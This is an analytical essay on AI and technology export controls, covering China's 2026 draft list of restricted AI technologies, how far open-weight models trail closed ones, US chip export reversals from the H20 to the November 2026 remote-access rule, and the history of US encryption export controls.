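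China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a draft on October 16, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Officials took comments until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad.

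Some entries concern abilities that also worried American officials. China would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software flaws, according to a ministry spokesperson in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A strong general-purpose model can do some of both, so the effect on open release depends on whether officials decide such a model contains the listed technology.

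For now, the Chinese authorities seem to want releases to continue. The spokesperson promised nearly automatic licences for open-sourcing AI, and on October 22 an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. So China has created a way to restrict its open models but has not yet used it to stop one. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the releases if it chose.

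Beijing has reasons to keep allowing open release. Webster cites the goodwill and business that come from having Chinese models in workflows around the world. He also says Chinese companies struggle to serve many users while American controls limit their supply of chips, and open release lets users supply their own hardware. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using the models, since surveillance of the Chinese internet would probably expose the dissidents anyway. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

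China's draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's June order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying controlled models overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and APIs. Like the American rule of January 2025, it would control transfers that the government cannot undo, but not services that a host can switch off later. If Beijing stopped new releases, Airbnb could keep running its existing copy of Qwen, but that copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

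### How far open models trail closed ones

The main limit on any restriction of a closed model is the time until an open one can do the same things. Epoch AI estimates this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous autumn, Epoch AI had estimated a slightly shorter lag of three months.

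| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

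The British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched. An open model can equal a closed one on a popular benchmark and still do much worse on long tasks that few benchmarks cover.

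The House chairmen believe the gap in hacking ability has become dangerously short. They cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch used a broader index to estimate a gap of six to seven months for a Zhipu model, GLM-5.3. The two figures are close, and neither amounts to a sudden collapse of the American lead. The chairmen have better grounds for doubting that a six-month gap was ever safe.

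AI abilities also get cheaper to use after they spread. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the price of a given benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. The rate also varies widely by benchmark. The paper cites another estimate that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

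As the price falls, the capabilities a government has restricted will keep spreading after the first open model matches them. That model may need a cluster of expensive chips, which only companies and well-funded groups can use. Some months later, many more people will be able to use a cheaper one, including people whom no cloud company monitors.

### Distillation

Open models may be close to closed ones in capability partly because their makers learned from closed models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. The House chairmen write that federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fake accounts to harvest answers from American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress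 depends on this practice.

The evidence that the harvesting happened is stronger than the evidence for that conclusion. Counts of accounts and queries show what a company tried to do, but not how much its model improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and part of the House evidence is classified.

Anthropic never opened Mythos Preview to the public, so Chinese developers had little chance to collect its answers, yet an open model from Zhipu reportedly matched Mythos at writing exploits within five months. This suggests a rival can catch up with a particular model without distilling it. But Zhipu could have learned from other American models in the meantime, including Fable 5, which went back on sale on July 1. Fable's classifiers should have blocked many of the most useful cyber answers, but probably not the general coding that exploit-writing depends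 on.

If distillation does shorten the lag, restricting hosted access can lengthen it, so officials have a reason to act on access as well as on weights. They would need to act early, because a developer keeps the answers it has already collected. Verifying customers' identities and monitoring for accounts that appear to be collecting answers in bulk would do more to limit distillation than shutting a model off for everyone days after release.

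### How long a restriction on a closed model can matter

These estimates put an upper limit on what a restriction can achieve. Suppose an open model will match a closed one L days after the closed model's release. If the government imposes a restriction s days after release and keeps it for D days, the time during which it really denies people the ability is

denial = the smaller of D and (L − s)

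or nothing, if L is smaller than s. Lutnick's order took effect three days after the release of Fable 5 and kept the model off for 19 days. With a lag of six and a half months, or about 198 days, all 19 days fall inside the period when a restriction could matter. A two-year restriction that began on the day of release would deny the ability for only six and a half of its 24 months. For the remaining 17 and a half it would mostly cost the developer customers, who could switch to the open model.

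L should be the lag for the ability that worries the government, which can be very different from the average lag. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws from Amazon's report, so L was effectively zero for those flaws, even though Fable 5 was months ahead of any open model overall.

An order against a named model therefore loses most of its purpose in about half a year. A rule that applied to any model ahead of the best open ones would last longer, because it would cover newer systems as they appeared. The January 2025 rule set a threshold of this kind for weights. Such a rule could preserve a lead of several months for as long as closed developers stayed ahead, but it could not keep any single ability scarce for longer than open models took to catch up.

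The value of a lag of several months depends on how people use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing in April 2026, about five months before the comparable Zhipu model appeared. That is long enough for a software company to find and fix many flaws in its own code, but much less useful to a hospital or water utility that takes years to replace old equipment. Governments could achieve more by helping those organisations install fixes during the lag than by extending the restriction, because restricting a model after the lag ends achieves nothing.

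A government's own decisions could also lengthen or shorten the lag. If the Chinese government stopped approving open releases, the best open models would come mainly from American and European developers, whose open models have generally been weaker. Restrictions on closed American models would then matter for longer.

### Whether to publish the weights

Supporters of open release argue first that it promotes competition. NTIA argued that published weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals who could not build their own model. New America's Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) also cites benefits to research and public safety. Since the June 2026 shutdown, supporters can also argue that a business with its own copy of a model does not lose it when an official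 sends the developer a letter. For a foreign hospital or ministry, that may now be the best reason to choose an open model.

Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings, rerun the same test on the same version years later, and look for the hidden behaviour that the House chairmen fear. These methods still miss things, but they are the only way for outsiders to check a model without its maker's cooperation.

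The argument that open models help defenders is more evenly balanced. A bank's security team can run an open model on confidential code without sending it to another company, and can do legitimate work that Fable 5's classifiers would block. Attackers get the same freedom, as the bank breaches in South Korea illustrate. They also need to find only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to install patches everywhere. New abilities therefore probably favour attackers for a while after they become public, and defenders later.

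Much of the disagreement is about whether a comparable open model already exists. If one does, withholding another gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm. The case for caution is strongest for the first open model with some dangerous ability, because its release removes an existing barrier. NTIA's marginal-risk test supports both conclusions, provided someone applies it before the release.

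A developer can also publish in stages by hosting the model first, learning from several months of use and misuse, and publishing the weights once other open models have reached the same level. This lets it gather information before making an irreversible choice, and the eventual release adds little risk. The drawback is that small companies and researchers wait half a year for the weights and may switch to a Chinese model published in the meantime. A government could ask for such a delay only from developers in its own jurisdiction, and no American law requires one.

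## AI chips for China, restricted and released by turns

The Chinese companies that publish open models have trained most of them on American-designed chips, which the United States began restricting in 2022. It has reversed its decisions about chips more often than its decisions about models. Chips are harder to take back than hosted access, because American officials cannot switch them off once they are running in a Chinese data centre. They are easier to contain than published weights, because they cannot be copied by downloading.

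| Date | What the US government did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the strongest AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restricted slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Promised licences for the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Issued the Affiliates Rule, which covers companies that blacklisted firms own | Tighter |
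| November 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened sales of the much stronger H200, case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

### The H20 and its lost market

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department released broad controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised a year later. In between, Nvidia had kept selling to China by making versions of its chips, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. The revision closed that route by judging chips mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

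TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the new limits. Nvidia also gave it fast memory, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. On July 14, the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

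The government allowed the H20 sales without saying that the supercomputer risk had gone away. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said that sales would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and moving them to another company's chips takes time and money. Lutnick also tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Twenty security specialists and former officials wrote to him in protest, arguing that the H20 was very good at running models and that running them was becoming as important as training them.

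In August, President Trump added the condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the Chinese sales. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

Sales barely resumed. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when some buyers were probably stocking up before a ban, but only about $50 million worth in the three months to October, the first full quarter after the reversal. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied building. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, blamed politics and stronger competition inside China. Nobody can say how much of the loss came from the restriction itself, because Beijing already wanted its companies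 to buy Chinese chips, but the ban of about three months gave Beijing a good argument for that policy.

### Opening sales of the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the chip officials had considered too risky in April.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into the regulations on January 15. Officials had presumed that they would deny such licences, and they now agreed to consider each application on its merits. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD. An exporter has to certify that:

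- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

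The Bureau justified the change in one sentence, saying it was needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It estimated that the policy would bring 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork. It did not estimate how much computing power China would gain.

The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could charge a 25 percent import tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Using an import tariff probably avoided the constitutional objection to the earlier 15 percent charge.

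Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His opponents in Congress wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power. The two sides disagreed over whether Chinese buyers could get enough chips from domestic suppliers. In one of the few official estimates, Kessler, the Bureau's head, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

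Commerce approved far more than that, licensing 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Huawei would have needed more than four years to make 879,000 chips at its estimated 2025 rate. Chinese production has grown since, but Kessler's figure suggests that Chinese companies could not easily have done without American chips.

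The public learned these numbers only because Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish them on November 19. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) adds that companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips, so Commerce approved about a quarter of them. The committee also accuses Nvidia of asking to sell through possible fronts for smugglers.

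All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That looks bad for Commerce, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after their licences were approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. If they are right, the case-by-case review was less careful than the January policy implies.

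### Beijing keeps the chips out

A licence allows an exporter to ship a chip but does not require anyone to buy it. On July 14, 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) specifies that this included Hong Kong. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that Commerce was still licensing more buyers at the time and that both governments were watching the trade closely.

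China had set up its own licensing system. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, deciding case by case. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. James puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, less than the 150,000 listed for Tencent in the committee's records. American rules still presumed denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so the companies had few places to put the chips. Hong Kong may have been the easiest way to satisfy both policies, since it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

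Deliveries then increased. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which ended in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, or roughly a ninth of the number Commerce had approved by May. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million.

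On November 17 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang stepped down, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, although Commerce had not withdrawn its permission. The H200 could legally be sold to China for about a year, but it reached Chinese buyers in quantity for perhaps three or four months.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent American chips. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre, without any chip entering China. The Bureau had long treated such services as outside its authority and reaffirmed this position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

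The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide these applications case by case. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for the systems that recommend products and posts.

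"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s reach that level. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the limit. An operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across connected sites, because the rule counts their combined TPP.

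The licence requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre in Thailand that starts serving a Chinese laboratory two years after buying its chips needs a licence to do so. Operators who were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commerce cannot repossess their chips, but it can refuse to let them buy the next generation. That threat will work as long as American chips are clearly the best available.

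The rule also adds a licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions.

Smuggling is the best-supported part of the case for these measures. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide, but Huang himself acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Bureau also argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models for cyber-espionage and weapons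 development, but this is a forecast about future models.

An earlier mistake explains another part of the rule. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China. The January 2025 rule that also controlled model weights moved this requirement into a new worldwide system, which officials stopped enforcing four months later. Exporters were then unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. A year later, on May 31, the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Some of those chips had probably arrived while exporters thought that no licence was necessary.

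The November rule restores the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and formally deletes most of the 2025 rule, including the entry on model weights. Bringing that control back will require a new rule. Morrison Foerster warns that the Bureau now makes "contestable" statements about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so some operators may face questions about deals they made when the Bureau's advice permitted them.

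The Commerce Department may not have been the main force behind the change. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Six months earlier, the Bureau was approving hundreds of thousands of chips for some of the companies whose remote access it now restricts.

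### The Affiliates Rule as a bargaining counter

Commerce used another export control, the Affiliates Rule, mainly as leverage in trade talks, whether or not it had planned to. Before the rule, a company on the department's Entity List could often avoid the licence requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Commerce issued the rule on September 29, 2025, extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations.

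China responded in October with broad controls on rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, and each side agreed to suspend its new measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027.

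The notice contains no finding that subsidiaries have become less of a risk. Kessler, who signed it, noted that the Bureau had not considered the public's comments on the original rule. The administration could fairly reply that the supply of rare earths is also a matter of national security and justified the suspension. Even so, Beijing has learned that it can get an export control suspended by threatening to withhold something Americans need.

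The suspension leaves the text of the Affiliates Rule in place, so the rule returns in January unless the Bureau acts. Companies therefore have to keep tracing who owns their customers, even though the rule has been in force for only about six weeks.

### Congress and the defence bill

Some members of Congress want to stop the president from reopening sales so easily. In July 2026 they moved to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that this threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

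Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that negotiators expected to release the combined bill within days. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

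For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls, then restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that Chinese factories use to make chips.

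If the package becomes law, an administration could no longer reopen Blackwell sales with a social media post, as Trump did with H200 sales. It could still license H200s, subject to the 30-day review. Tracking would help officials find smuggled chips but would not let them turn the chips off. It could also make Chinese buyers more wary. China's regulator cited proposals in Congress to put trackers in exported chips when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025.

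Nvidia has changed its position too. In 2025 it lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. On November 30, 2026, it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that lets American auditors trace the chips.

### What Commerce can take back

Commerce has changed the legal restrictions quickly in both directions. It restricted the H20 with a letter and opened H200 sales with a rule that took effect the day it was published.

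A new restriction works well against future shipments and rented computing, but not against chips that buyers already have. A data centre can close a Chinese customer's account as quickly as Anthropic switched off Fable 5, although the customer keeps any model it has finished training. A delivered chip keeps working for years. The United States had banned sales of the H800 more than a year before DeepSeek released V3, and the chips in DeepSeek's cluster still ran as well as when they arrived. Such chips lose value gradually, because newer ones outperform them and Nvidia can refuse to service them.

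Lifting a restriction on chips has done less to bring customers back than lifting one on a hosted model. When Commerce lifted its restriction on Fable 5, users returned within a day because nothing better had replaced it and no other government blocked it. Most of Nvidia's H20 customers did not return after the US allowed sales again.

Repeated policy changes might lead a buyer to give up American chips even while sales are allowed. Suppose that moving to Chinese chips would cost a cloud company 40, in rewritten software and slower machines, and that losing its American supply without warning would cost it 100. If it expects a 10 percent chance of a ban each year, the chance of at least one ban in three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The expected loss is 27, which is less than 40, so the company stays with Nvidia. If it has watched American policy change several times and puts the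 yearly chance at 50 percent, the three-year figure is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. It is then better off moving, and it can't recover the cost of the move if licence policy changes again.

The example assumes that the company can get enough Chinese chips. If Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output was about right, most companies could not in 2025. A company that cannot switch will keep buying from Nvidia even if it doesn't trust Washington, so the MATCH Act could matter more in the long run than another ban on a particular chip. By August 2026, though, James was already describing Chinese-made chips as dominating the domestic market.

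### Whether alternating controls still work

Some evidence suggests that controls can limit Chinese companies even after a lapse. Companies asked to export 3.4 million chips to China in six months, so Chinese customers were probably not content with local products. The Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of those chips, so exporters could not legally ship the rest even while sales were open.

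Critics of alternating between bans and reopenings can point to Nvidia's sales. Huang said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Each ban gave Chinese chipmakers customers and a reason to expand, while each reopening offered American chips to buyers who had less reason to trust the supply. On this view, the United States lost all the sales a ban would lose, then gave up part of the ban's benefit by letting chips through.

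The two sides are partly measuring different things. The unmet requests for chips are evidence that a control can deny computing power. Nvidia's lost market is evidence against Lutnick's claim that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent, because buyers stay dependent only if they expect the supply to last. A government could pursue either aim with a steady policy, but sales meant to keep developers dependent also give them the computing power it wants to deny.

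The 2026 lapse did limited damage to the policy of denying China chips, mainly because Beijing turned most of them away. If it had accepted them, Chinese companies could have received nearly 880,000 chips by the time the November rule began requiring licences for data centres that rent these companies the equivalent of 760. The Commerce Department could then have restricted the rented chips, but not those already delivered.

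## Encryption software, from export licence to free release

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Smugglers have to carry AI chips across a border, but this software could leave the United States over a telephone line, and whoever received it could copy it for free. The US government treated its export like that of weapons until 1996, then gave up most of the control in January 2000.

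### A munition with a 40-bit limit

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and it can read fewer of them when foreigners encrypt well. Until the 1970s it had a near-monopoly on American cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress. When companies began selling encryption to the public, the State Department kept it on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the department. Officials had no deadline for deciding, and courts could not review their decisions.

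In 1992 the software industry won an exception for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. An n-bit key is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested about 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 computer. The table shows how long that machine would have needed to try every key.

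| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

The student found a 40-bit key in eight days, because a search succeeds about halfway through on average. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The Council also estimated that such searches become roughly 1,000 times easier every 15 years as computers improve. Software built to a fixed limit therefore protected its users less each year.

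Exporters also had to weaken the step in which two computers agree on a key. That step often relies on public-key methods, which are secure because certain calculations with very large numbers are hard to undo. In exported software, those numbers could be at most 512 bits long.

No law limited the encryption that Americans could buy at home, but many still got the export version. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in American shops and offered a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the downloadable version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not.

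### How PGP got out

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and gave it away. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group. Zimmermann said that nobody should download or use it outside the United States, but nothing stopped foreigners from doing so. By 1993 federal prosecutors were investigating him for possible export violations. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then PGP was among the most widely used systems for secure email.

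The National Research Council explained why officials had pursued the PGP case. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might. The regulations did not mention the number of users, so officials could rely only on the general ban on unlicensed exports. Prosecutors could use the ban to frighten other programmers, but not to recover the copies of PGP already released.

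Officials had just as much trouble with books. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* contained printed source code, the human-readable form of a program, and came with a disk holding the same code. The State Department let people export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers ridiculed the decision with comments such as "They think that terrorists can't type?" The Council saw some sense in it, because typing takes effort and introduces errors, and governments usually have to combine several small obstacles to deny a capability. But with software, only one person has to get past the obstacle. In 1997 PGP's supporters legally exported the source code of a new version as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned them and put the program online.

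### The steps to release

The Clinton administration tried to permit strong encryption while keeping a way to read encrypted communications. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to unlock a call. The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought telephones containing the chip.

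Clipper also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the key, and the receiving chip verified the block with a checksum of only 16 bits. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try forged blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,536 attempts on average. The call was then strongly encrypted, but investigators could not get the key from the block.

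Officials next promoted key recovery, in which a company or another trusted party keeps the spare keys. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop and market products that had it. This permission was to last two years. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length.

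| From | Longest keys under the easier rules | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Mass-market software, reviewed once |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | A plan for key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | One review, with no plan for key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length | One review, then reports on sales |

Exporters usually preferred to deal with the Commerce Department because the law required it to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. Clinton removed that advantage for encryption by declaring that exports could harm national security even if foreigners sold comparable products, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information. For the next three years, proof that such products were available abroad could influence politicians but gave exporters no legal claim to a licence.

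Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the control on different grounds. He had invented an encryption method and wanted to publish it, post a program that used it and discuss both at open meetings. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids such rules. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech. She later ruled against the State Department's controls and then against the Commerce Department's.

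A federal appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. That September the court cancelled the panel's opinion and decided to rehear *Bernstein v. United States* before a larger group of judges. Commerce changed the rule before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate decision. In a separate case in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

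Congress was also pressing for change. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill called the PROTECT Act in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and House committees were working on a similar one. On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that it would simplify the controls, and it issued the new rule on January 14, 2000.

The rule let companies export encryption of any strength to most private buyers abroad. Commerce still reviewed each product before sale, required reports after export, and required licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern", according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Programmers could post source code online if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. In 2021, Commerce dropped that requirement for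 published code that uses standard methods. Companies still have to submit some products for review and file regular reports, and exports to embargoed countries remain banned.

Officials therefore kept most of the legal powers they needed to restrict encryption again. They could issue another rule to lengthen the reviews or lower the permitted key length, but they could no longer expect either step to keep strong encryption from anyone who wanted it.

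### What the evidence could show

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting encryption products worldwide in 1993 to show that foreign buyers had alternatives. By March 1996 it had found 1,181 American and foreign products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues continued the survey at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999).

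| Date of survey | Foreign products | Countries that made them |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit method the US government had approved in the 1970s. Britain made the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers found them by searching the web, reading trade magazines and asking for tips on mailing lists. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers worked for a software company. These ties gave them a reason to count generously, although anyone could check the published list.

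The product counts did not measure quality. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable on average, but the National Research Council had found serious weaknesses when it read brochures and manuals from the earlier survey. One British program accepted a single character as a key. Another foreign manual recommended an invented word of six to eight letters. Ignoring case, there are about 209 billion eight-letter combinations (26⁸), fewer than a fifth of the number of 40-bit keys, so a customer who followed that advice would have had less protection than the American export version gave. The survey's organisers had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products.

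The counts also left out how people used encryption. Most customers wanted it built into a word processor or an email program, without installing anything else. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in, and concluded that American software still dominated the world market. The controls could therefore keep encryption out of ordinary use even though a determined buyer had hundreds of products to choose from. But the study also found that customers could not measure how strong the encryption really was, and sometimes chose foreign products because they were labelled as stronger.

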